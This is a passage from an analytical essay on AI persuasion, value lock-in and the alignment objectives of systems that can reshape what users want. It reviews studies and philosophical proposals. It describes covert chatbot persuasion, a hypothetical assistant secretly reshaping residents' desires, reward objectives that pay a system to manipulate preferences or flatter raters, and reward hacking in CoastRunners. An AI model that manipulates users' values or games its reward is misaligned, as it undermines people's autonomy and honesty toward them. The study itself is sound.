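Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with people who are good at persuasion. Across four experiments, 6,923 volunteers had 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, talked with an AI system or a human for about a quarter of an hour, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. The AI systems beat ordinary volunteers by 8.2 points,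 professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours.

The last experiment measured behaviour. After the conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

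The AI systems apparently had an advantage because they made more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers held them to a debater's typing speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against them. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart. This suggests that the conversations mainly changed what people believed about a policy. Someone who supports a tax because she has become convinced it will help poor families has the same values as before. Deceiving her is wrong, but correct information would undo the effect, whereas it would not undo a Delta's conditioning.

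In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the same people, which is rare in this field. For most, about ten months had passed. Among the 2,782 who answered again about policy, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When people had another chance to donate, about four and a half months after the fundraising conversation, the researchers could no longer detect any effect. An average effect of 1.9 points after ten months is still remarkable for a single 15-minute conversation, but most of the change in opinion wore off, whereas the Hatchery's results last for life.

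### Outside the laboratory

Volunteers in these experiments have agreed to listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that persuasion by language model costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, which makes it cheaper but not dramatically so. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, observes that there is no sign of such effects in the real world, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use systems that out-argue champion debaters.

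A chatbot company doesn't have this problem, because its users come back voluntarily. It could try to influence them a little at a time, without telling them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third did too, then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

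Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single open conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues infer that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anyone to have such a conversation.

This is the most reassuring result so far for anyone worried about controlled populations, but it has limits. The covert group may not have heard many arguments, because a given economic policy probably doesn't come up often when people ask for recipes or help with a spreadsheet. Huxley's Beta children hear their lessons far more often, starting before they have any opinions. The participants were adults who already had a view, and the experiment measured that view rather than what they wanted from life.

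### Opinions, habits and values

None of these studies did enough to measure a change in someone's values. Researchers would have to ask people what they care about, randomly assign some of them to an AI system that encourages them to care about something else, and ask again long afterwards. They would also have to rule out new information as the cause of any difference. Hackenburg and colleagues waited long enough but asked about policies, not values. They mention earlier work in which chatbots changed people's moral stance. That is closer to a change in values, but a moral stance on one issue can also depend on beliefs about the facts.

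*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) comes closer to measuring a change in what people want. Researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned personal topics to some participants and impersonal topics to others, and let the rest choose. Before the trial, participants reported whether they would choose an AI system, a human or both for a conversation about personal matters. According to the paper's title, emotional support from an AI system "shifts preferences even when it is not" chosen.

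Whom people confide in matters more than their view on a tax, and here nobody had given the chatbot the goal of changing it. If people come to prefer confiding in the chatbot, its maker's satisfaction figures will probably improve too. But such a shift may reflect a change in what people want or only in what they believe. After a month of confiding in a chatbot, a woman may want something different from a confidant, perhaps constant availability more than a shared history. Or she may want what she always wanted and have learned that the chatbot provides it better or worse than she expected. In both cases, she would give the same answer when the researchers asked whom she would choose.

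## What is lost if a contented population can no longer change its values?

In experiments, most of the change in opinion that AI systems caused wore off within a year. A population's values also keep changing without interference, as people age, argue, meet strangers and have children who disagree with them. Value lock-in nearly stops this change. A controller may cause it deliberately, as the rulers of Huxley's World State do. It can also happen without a controller, if people and the AI systems they consult keep reinforcing the same views. Or people may choose it, by binding themselves to values they hope never to lose. All three populations might be equally contented, but only the first could accuse someone of imposing its values.

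### Making values last on purpose

No ruler has yet made a society's values permanent. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks this is because rulers die, cannot determine what their successors will value, and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, could remove each of these limits.

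The argument about institutions comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. In MacAskill's retelling, a dominant power wants to keep a constitution in force forever. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce that constitution, and builds every military and police robot to obey it. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, in case someone destroys one. The enforcing systems will change as they learn, so the power regularly reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it.

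Copying or designing people could also fix a society's values in place. If Stalin could have copied his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler who could choose the next generation's preferences would not need police. MacAskill thinks the citizens of a dictatorship after AGI would probably support it sincerely, because someone designed them to, whereas people in *The Handmaid's Tale* secretly hate their regime. Values could also become fixed without a dictator, if parents everywhere chose children who shared their morals. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly because old scientists die. If moral progress works the same way, designing our descendants to share our values could end it.

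Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define value lock-in by how much uncertainty remains about which values powerful actors will end up with. Before lock-in, many different values are possible. Afterwards, powerful actors are unlikely to adopt any but a few of them. So a regime counts as locked in if its leaders could change their minds but almost certainly never will.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias about an earlier version of the argument, the economist Robin Hanson objects that lock-in requires a single power with stable values to take over everything. He thinks this could happen only if an AI rapidly improved itself until nobody could compete, which he doubts. Even then, he expects competition from aliens in about a billion years. MacAskill's 2025 essay partly answers the objection about a single power, because it allows for lock-in by a country that merely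 holds its own against the others, or through treaties that AGIs enforce on both sides. Holden Karnofsky, who had made a similar case, conceded in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and rested on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* has since made the argument more fully.

The plan still depends on giving an AGI exactly the intended goal, which nobody can do reliably at present. A constitution also has to be applied to cases its drafters never imagined, and a perfect copy of the original AGI may have no good answer to those. But these objections mostly count against values lasting for millions of years, and even a few centuries would be bad enough for the people living under a regime.

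### Narrowing that nobody intends

Chatbots learn from what people write, people absorb what chatbots tell them, and the next chatbots learn from those people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop reduces the variety of people's ideas and eventually leaves them with false beliefs that evidence can hardly shift.

In one mathematical model, an AI system and a group of people all try to estimate the same quantity. The people take noisy measurements and never talk to each other. Each person tells the AI their current belief, and the AI pools these beliefs and announces the result. Each person then combines the announcement with their own measurements, but mistakenly treats the announcement as independent evidence when it already includes their own opinion. They therefore count that opinion twice, and the AI includes the inflated version in its next announcement.

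The effect depends on how much the AI and the people trust each other. Suppose the AI gives each person's report a weight of λ₁ and each person gives the AI's announcement a weight of λ₂, where 1 means accepting it at face value. With N − 1 people, each trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, early errors fade and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is above 1, early errors grow faster than new measurements can correct them, and the probability that anyone's estimate converges on the truth is zero. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are slightly above 0.1. At a product of 1.1, an early mistake weighs about 117 times as much after fifty trips.

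A chatbot with millions of users will not necessarily mislead them all. Qiu and colleagues point out that people give less weight to each member of a larger group, and that fact-checking and an AI system's own sources of knowledge counteract the loop. The model also concerns a quantity with a right answer. If values have no right answers, the same process could lead everyone to agree without making anyone wrong.

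Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in words, using a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The model played 100 people with opinions on a contested topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that they consulted, which got its opinions from them. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two opposed camps, but after 200 rounds almost all were at about 0.9. The simulated people had instructions to trust the authority, though, and language models may be easier to persuade than people are.

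The researchers looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with older GPT models over about a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts, arranged them in a tree with related concepts close together, and measured how widely the concepts in users' messages were spread. They were most interested in the 2.5% of concepts about morality, politics or religion. If the loop exists, variety should start to fall faster when a GPT version trained on newer human data replaces an old one. The trend for these value-laden concepts turned downwards at all three replacements the researchers could examine.

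The rest of the evidence is less consistent. Over the whole period, the variety of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users, they estimated a loss of variety on all six measures after new versions were released, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant, and the main one was not. They say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version may be better at certain tasks and so attract different requests. What people type is also a poor guide to what they value, since a student can ask for ten essays on Calvinism without becoming a Calvinist. And a fall in variety is much less than lock-in, because variety can recover.

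A personal assistant might instead hold each user's values close to where they used to be. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has one. The assistant keeps a running picture of its user's values, based on her past, and its influence draws her back towards that picture. Meanwhile, conditions change, and so do the values that suit them. If conditions drift steadily, a user with no friends to influence her ends up behind by (1 + α/λ)/w steps, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture of her, and w is how fast she learns from experience. The model's default for w is 0.05, which gives these results:

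| Assistant's pull (α) | Speed of updating (λ) | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 |

With the default settings (second row), the assistant doubles the delay. Faster updating removes most of the harm. In a simulation with a sudden, extreme change in conditions, users whose assistants strongly influenced them stayed badly adapted but kept using the assistants. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In their model, people stop using an assistant when it no longer matches their values, but not when both they and the assistant are poorly adapted to the world.

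Much of this follows from the assumptions, because an assistant that can only pull people backwards is bound to slow them down. A real one might tell its user something that changed her mind sooner. The model also treats people as better off the closer their values are to those that suit their surroundings. By that measure, a Delta is very well off and an early opponent of slavery was badly off. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting one's society can be morally necessary.

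How much these loops matter depends on how far people let AI systems decide for them. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use "delegation" only for basing an important decision on an AI system's answer with little checking or thought. They say nobody knows how common this is, since most studies measure people's willingness to use AI or what they report about using it. They also argue that even if a company filters machine-written text out of its training data, the text people write will not give an independent view if chatbots have already influenced how people think, which would leave researchers in the same position as someone looking for an unconditioned Delta.

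Delegation would narrow a population's values only if the systems people consult tend to favour the same things. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit advice forums to three models from different companies. All three put exploration and growth ahead of benevolence and connection, so asking a second chatbot may not give people a very different view. But the models had to pick an option without explaining it, which is not how people usually get advice. AI advice can also show people alternatives they would never have considered, as Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say.

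### If everyone approves

One concern about a population whose values have become fixed, by whatever means, is that those values may be mistaken even if everyone is happy with them. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes his own infallibility. Whole generations have held beliefs that later generations found absurd, so general agreement does not protect against error. In Mill's view, we are justified in relying on a belief only if others have been free to dispute it.

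If a slaveholding society had permanently fixed its values in 1700, the result would have been disastrous for the slaves, but the slaveholders might have stayed contented. Mill's argument therefore shows that fixing values is dangerous more convincingly than it shows that doing so harms the people who approve of it. Those people may still be harmed if the world changes and their wants do not. For example, people who can enjoy only what the local river provides will suffer if it dries up. A controller could promise to keep the river flowing, but would then have to foresee everything that might stop it.

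A society that may be wrong about its values does not always gain by staying open to change, because its values can also get worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that a society's values are good. In each century, bad values have a 20% chance of becoming good, and good values have a 5% chance of going bad. After a century, the chance that its values are good is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2, which is still 80%. Staying open would raise that chance only if bad values were more than four times as likely to improve as good values were to decline. Mill would say that free discussion makes improvement that much more likely. This is plausible where people can weigh reasons, but less so where a controller has already damaged their ability to do that. There is still a good case for waiting before making values permanent, because an open society can do that later, when it knows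 more, whereas a society that has already done it may be unable to reopen the question.

Later generations may also have a complaint. In 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution should expire after nineteen years. Madison replied that this would make government unstable, and that the living owe something to the dead for the improvements they inherit. Both men assumed that the next generation would form its own opinions. If a regime's founders also design their descendants' preferences, those descendants are like Petersen's laundry worker, and it is just as hard to say that the design has harmed them. It is easier to object that the designers made a decision for them that every earlier generation could make for itself.

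Another answer is that people need to be able to revise their aims, even if they never do. The philosopher John Rawls made this ability central to his account of what citizens need. Two violinists might both love music all their lives, though only the first could have given it up if she had found good reason to. If neither ever wants to stop, their lives may feel exactly the same. But the first violinist's lifelong approval is some evidence that the violin was good for her, while the second's is not, because she would have approved whatever it did to her. If a whole population were like the second violinist, none of its members could find out that something had gone wrong.

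Defenders of lock-in can reply that every stable society holds some values fixed, and that some values deserve to last. The German constitution forbids amendments that abandon the protection of human dignity, and few people think this wrongs the Germans. A person who could never bring herself to torture anyone doesn't seem to lack anything either, and the world would be better if everyone were like her.

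This reply is right about particular values, so not every value must stay open to revision. But the German clause restricts what parliament may do, and leaves citizens free to argue that it is a mistake and able to notice a new kind of indignity that its drafters overlooked. A controller who makes an idea unthinkable prevents both. The case against fixing values is therefore strongest as a case for protecting people's ability to question and correct them. A society that protected that ability permanently would also be making something permanent, but it needs that ability to discover its other mistakes.

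### Free not to be free

MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and a party loyalist could make his loyalty permanent. Others might make similar changes under social pressure. A person could also protect the change by giving himself a desire to keep it. If freely choosing values makes them one's own, the zealot's values seem to be his own, since nobody imposed them on him.

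Mill considered a similar case in *On Liberty*, that of a man who sells himself into slavery. He thought the law should not enforce the sale, because freedom cannot require that someone be "free not to be free". We normally leave a man's choices alone because choosing something is evidence that he finds it desirable, or at least endurable, and because we value his freedom. By selling himself, he gives up all future use of that freedom, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose.

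People make other irreversible choices, such as having a child, and Mill's argument can't be a reason to forbid them all. The slave's choice differs because he gives up nearly every later choice at once. Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast, gave up only one choice, and only briefly. Agreeing to such a limited restriction can make later control legitimate, even if he screams to be let go. The zealot is closer to the slave, and his case is worse in one respect, because the slave may still regret his choice.

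When a whole population gives up control, some people will have voted against it and others will not have been born yet. A free choice can bind at most the people who made it. This matters for a dispute that began among AI companies in November 2026 over whether humans should hand decisions to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person).

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic think humanity will, and often should, safely hand over some authority to AI. They argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare handing over authority to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer. Mills quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that in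 life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over", though Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected any "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted humans to surrender their free will. In his statement, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that defenders of autocracy have always promised better and faster decisions, and that even if they were right, nobody should trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks this applies "word for word" to government by AI. He distinguished governing people from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug. His view of AI doing such tasks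 is mixed, and he said people may prefer to do some things themselves even when AI does them better. He accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman sided with him against the slogans.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) observes that Amodei did not address his previous remarks. That is not quite fair, since he defended his remark about autonomous weapons, and his distinction between governing and performing tasks could cover the one about life-critical cases. But Castro (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that governing and performing tasks are becoming harder to separate. An AI system that decides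 which patients to treat first is performing a task and, to some extent, governing people.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi finds Amodei's denial consistent with his public record and calls the Axios framing uncharitable. But he also argues that no company has a workable way to keep humans in charge of superintelligent AI, and that not building it is the only alternative to a handover that isn't at least as bad. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes a related objection, that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such systems at all, and nobody has held that vote. Amodei's appeal to democracy doesn't settle the matter. A people that voted to let an AI rule it permanently would be using its right to self-determination to give up that right, as a person does in Mill's example of selling oneself into slavery.

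Not everyone agrees that human control is worth much in itself. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, defended it in a lecture at Harvard, and a critic in The Harvard Salient complained that he had said nothing about virtue. People who stay in charge may use their freedom badly, and the critic thinks human activity is valuable because it is good, not because humans do it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks only control matters. But it gives no reason to prefer a population that cannot improve, since on most accounts virtue includes being able to see that one has been wrong.

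A handover might also happen without anyone deciding on it. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, the written version of Ball's lecture, describes an imagined company whose AI systems do almost everything better than people. If human managers only slow the company down, competition will push them to give up control, and the same will happen at its rivals. Each owner makes a free choice, but none chooses a world in which humans no longer direct the economy. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He told her it was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other option. Mill took a person's choice as evidence that he finds its results desirable or at least endurable. The choice is much weaker evidence when he thinks he had no alternative.

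## What should an AI system serve if it can shape what people value?

As people leave more decisions to AI systems, it matters more what those systems are for. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compared the main options: following people's instructions, carrying out what they meant, satisfying their preferences, promoting their interests or acting on moral values. Following instructions literally is the easiest to fault. An AI system trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles, scoring highly, and never finished the race. Gabriel also warned that developers can't settle what AI should serve by studying what people choose, because people may choose badly.

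The question is harder when a system can influence its users, because it can then change the instructions and preferences it is supposed to serve. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), alignment researchers rarely try to define values. They usually turn the preferences people have shown into a score and train a model to increase that score.

Suppose a city gives every resident an AI assistant and secretly sets it to talk them out of wanting what the city can't supply and to make them love what it already provides. After a year or two, the residents have stopped complaining and don't know why. A good proposal should rule out this programme but allow a piano teacher to help a pupil enjoy lessons she hated at first, or a therapist to help a client stop dreading crowds, although they change what people want too.

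### Present wants and past wants

One simple rule is to give people whatever they want at the time, but this can reward a system for changing what they want. In the ten-round example, a system earned 13.5 points by changing a woman's tastes and only 10 by leaving them alone. The city's assistant would do well under this rule for the same reason.

An AI system scored by what people wanted before they met it can reinforce harmful values they already had. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user called Charlie values when he first arrives. If he approves of his unhealthy habits of thought then, the chatbot will probably keep encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them later. A fixed standard can also keep earlier manipulation in place. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, and he later loses interest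 by chance, the system scores best by converting him again. Asking him for his latest opinions may not help, because once converted, he will ask to stay as he is.

An AI system that serves a person's original values can still change what that person wants. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it until his AI assistant pushes him. Becoming a poet changes what he wants. He now dislikes the life and scores every step of it at minus 10, but by his original ambition, the assistant should keep him writing.

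Tomašev and colleagues base their case against freezing people's preferences on the work of two philosophers. L. A. Paul argues that some experiences transform a person in ways she can't grasp beforehand, so an assistant that anchors her to her present values may keep her from having those experiences. Richard Pettigrew proposes weighing the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. This is humane when someone is deciding whether to have a child, but a controller can exploit it. The woman has her old tastes in one of the ten rounds and her new tastes in the other nine, so weighting each round equally would give the new tastes 90% of the weight.

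### Eight ways of keeping score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system whose users can change, including the two rules above. The table shows how each applies to the ten-round example, with the city's programme as the change, on the assumption that the woman's standards would have stayed the same without the system.

| Objective | What the system aims for | Result for the programme |
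|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The highest total, scoring each round by her standards in that round | Favours it, 13.5 to 10 |
| Final reward | The highest total by her standards at the end | Favours it, 13.5 to 10 |
| Initial reward | The highest total by her standards at the start | Rules it out, 1.8 to 10 |
| Natural shifts reward | The highest total by the standards she would have had in each round without the system | Rules it out, 1.8 to 10 |
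| Constrained real-time reward | The highest real-time total that leaves her standards developing as they would have without the system | Rules it out, whatever it scores |
| Myopic reward | The highest score in the next round only | Rules it out, 0 to 1 |
| Privileged reward | The highest total by standards the designers have chosen as correct | Depends on the designers |
| ParetoUD | A plan no worse than doing nothing by any standards she could come to have | Rules it out, 1.8 to 10 by her old standards |

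Five of the eight objectives rule out the programme. But lessons can have exactly the same scores as manipulation, as with Bob and the piano, and all five would then rule out the lessons too. The scores don't include secrecy or who is influencing whom and why, so an objective that uses only the scores can't distinguish lessons from manipulation in such cases.

Each objective has further faults. Final reward has the advantage that people often judge better in hindsight, but it ignores what they thought before the system influenced them. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings, in which people judge a reply after reading it. A reply that flatters them or hides information may be rated highly. Natural shifts reward lets standards change, but only as they would have changed anyway, so it doesn't reward helping people change in ways they couldn't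 manage alone. It can also lead the system to push Derek into poetry. Constrained real-time reward forbids that, but in most of the examples the only plan it recommends is to do nothing. A myopic system has no incentive to pursue a slow programme, but it will choose a soothing or misleading reply that earns immediate reward.

Privileged reward can endorse the piano teacher's lessons and reject the city's programme, because designers choose the standards for judging them. One version, "coherent extrapolated volition", uses what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. But the objective doesn't specify which standards are correct. Mond, for example, would choose those of a contented Delta.

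With ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues try to avoid making that choice (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"). For every set of standards θ that the person could come to have, a plan must satisfy

EU_θ(plan) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing)

where EU_θ is the expected total score by those standards. From the plans that pass, the system picks one that no other passing plan beats by some standards while at least matching it by all the rest.

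This protects the woman's old self from the city, but it also gives a veto to every self the system could create, including those it never should. Suppose the assistant could find her better films of the kind she already likes. If it could also turn her into someone who hates such films, that possible self's objection would block the improvement. In Bob's case, only inaction passes the test. Carroll and colleagues accept that the test may be too strict. They suggest that where it permits no action, people should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

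They conclude that each of the eight either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They are still fairly hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing without a theory of how to do it.

### How the change comes about

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems must neither change the values of people and societies illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. For Ammann, a change's legitimacy depends on how it happened, not on whether the new values are better.

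Ammann's examples all end with someone loving jazz. Daniel is bored by it but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely until he hears what a friend hears in it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches jazz videos because a recommender keeps suggesting them, and becomes obsessed. The proposed test is self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel passes, Elsa fails, and Finley is somewhere in between, since nobody coerced him but the interest that the company running the recommender had in his attention shaped what he saw.

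The city's programme is illegitimate by this test, because residents can't stop something they don't know about. The therapy client, by contrast, knows what she is there for and can leave. This difference is a better reason to distinguish the two cases than any of the eight scores provides. But a secret programme that made everybody kinder would also be illegitimate by this test, which some people will find hard to accept.

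Compulsory schooling is a more serious difficulty for the test. A seven-year-old did not choose her lessons and can't stop them, so a strict reading would rule out much of primary education. Some theories of autonomy ask instead whether she will be able to revise what she was taught when she is older, which seems more reasonable. But the test would then depend partly on what the lessons leave her able to do, and not only on how the change came about.

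The other half of Ammann's demand counts against any system that holds people to their old wants. This can happen through what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls "value collapse", in which people who put a number on something they value tend to stop noticing what the number leaves out. Teachers who watch grades, for example, may overlook curiosity. Similarly, an assistant that picks hobbies to suit a fixed list of its user's values will never suggest the one that might have taught her to care about something new. She may be satisfied with its suggestions, which makes the loss hard to detect.

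### The standards of a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is only a sign of what matters to them. Some options are so different that a person has no preference between them. And when a person's preferences change, telling an AI to satisfy them leaves open whether it should satisfy the old ones or the new ones.

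A common remedy is to serve the preferences people would have if they were better informed. This works when preferences change through learning, as when a man stops wanting a food after finding out it makes him ill. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it fails when someone's values themselves change, because the later values may be no better informed than the earlier ones. For example, a resident who has come to love her factory job may have no false beliefs about it.

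Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that an assistant handling many kinds of request can have an incentive to steer users towards those that score highest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it can score 5 by planning a user's party and 9 by choosing her music. If it adds up its scores over time, it gains by coaxing her to ask for music. They suggest giving the system incomplete preferences, so that it would rank different ways of planning the party and different ways of choosing the music, but would not rank one task against the other. It should then have no consistent tendency to push her towards either. They admit it is unclear how to engineer this at scale.

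Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should aim to meet standards suited to its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the matter. A general-purpose assistant would aim at the ideal of a good assistant. It would not presume to know what its user values, and it would help her understand hard choices but leave them to her. It would let her values develop without manipulating or restricting them, and it might refuse to help her hurt someone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something similar when they ask raters whether a reply is helpful or harmless, since these questions are more about standards than about the rater's personal preferences.

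A good assistant would not run the city's programme, just as a good doctor would not sedate patients to stop them complaining. The proposal still allows piano lessons and therapy, because teachers and therapists have their own standards, which let them push people in ways that an assistant perhaps shouldn't. But it depends on sound ideas of what makes a good teacher or assistant. In Huxley's World State, an assistant that hands out soma would count as good, and negotiation would not correct this if everyone negotiating had been conditioned in the Hatchery.

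### A budget for influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) assume that AI systems will influence people whatever their designers do, and try to limit how much. They divide a person's preferences into four layers: passing wants, practical goals, the commitments that make up her identity, and her values. The system pursues what it estimates would improve her well-being, but only through plans that meet certain constraints. The most important constraint for a controlled population is bounded influence, which compares her preferences under the AI system with how they would have developed under some other arrangement, called the reference path.

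Let θₜ stand for her preferences at time t, π for the system's plan and π₀ for the reference. The gap between them at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

where E[θₜ | π] is her expected state under the plan, averaged over the ways things might go, and d is a measure of distance. A plan is acceptable only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δₘₐₓ at every step.

B is a budget for the total divergence over the whole period, and δₘₐₓ is a cap on the divergence at any one step.

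Suppose we score one resident's desire to leave her factory job from 0 to 100 and define the distance between two scores as their difference. Without the assistant, her desire would fade a little each month. For this example, we use invented limits: a budget of 20 and a cap of 5.

| | Start | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference path | 80 | 78 | 76 | 74 | 72 | |
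| Fast programme | 80 | 68 | 56 | 44 | 32 | |
| Gap | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Slow programme | 80 | 77 | 74 | 71 | 68 | |
| Gap | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The fast programme breaks the cap in the first month and the budget in the second. The slow programme passes, but if it continued at the same rate, it would break both limits in the sixth month, when the gap reached 6 and the total 21. If the city instead started a new count every four months, measuring from her level of interest at that point, the slow programme would never break either limit. After five counts, her interest in leaving would be down to 20, rather than the 40 it would otherwise have been.

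The budget adds up deviations from the reference path, so over a long period it penalizes a lasting cure more than a temporary disturbance. Suppose an AI therapist moves a client 4 points from the path in the first month and she stays there. The total grows by 4 every month and exceeds the limit of 20 in the sixth, although she hasn't changed any further. Manipulation that moved her just as far but then wore off could stay within the budget. The formula also compares averages, so it allows a plan that is equally likely to raise or lower her score by 20 points, which leaves her expected score unchanged.

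Whether bounded influence would stop ordinary help depends mostly on the reference path. Kanwal and Tran say this might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. If the reference for the piano pupil is a life without lessons, the limits will stop the lessons soon after they begin to work. If the reference is what a human teacher would have achieved, an AI teacher can do about as much, but not much more. The same goes for therapy. But somebody has to choose which human to compare the AI with, and the city could choose its own propagandists.

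There is also no reference path that nobody has influenced. Without an AI system, a Delta's preferences are the ones the Hatchery gave him. A system that taught him to love roses would break the limits if those preferences were the reference, and one that left him as he is would pass. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparison with no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences carry harm, as with addiction or discrimination, and that protecting people's agency may then require intervention. The path is also hard to find in practice, because once everyone in the city has the assistant, no resident is left to show how people would have developed without it.

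Kanwal and Tran propose four other constraints, but a thorough programme could get past most of them. Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, which the programme removes. Reflective endorsement requires that her final preferences not lead her to regret what happened, and by then she is glad of it. Epistemic integrity forbids making her factual beliefs less accurate where they shape what she wants. This would stop a programme that relied on lies, but perhaps not one that relied on habit and praise.

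Empowerment is more promising. It requires the system to protect a person's options, and her ability to reconsider, when the system is unsure what she wants. This could stop the programme at the start. But the duty weakens as the system grows more confident about her preferences, and a successful programme makes them very easy to predict.

### Flourishing as a target

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) think that AI systems should actively help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. The team includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare alignment research today to psychology when it mostly studied mental illness and rarely studied what makes a life go well. They don't choose between theories of well-being, and expect pleasure, achieved goals, close relationships and good character to support one another. An assistant might,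 for example, give a user's long-term projects more weight than her impulses. Its developers could check whether people it had helped with a task could later do it alone.

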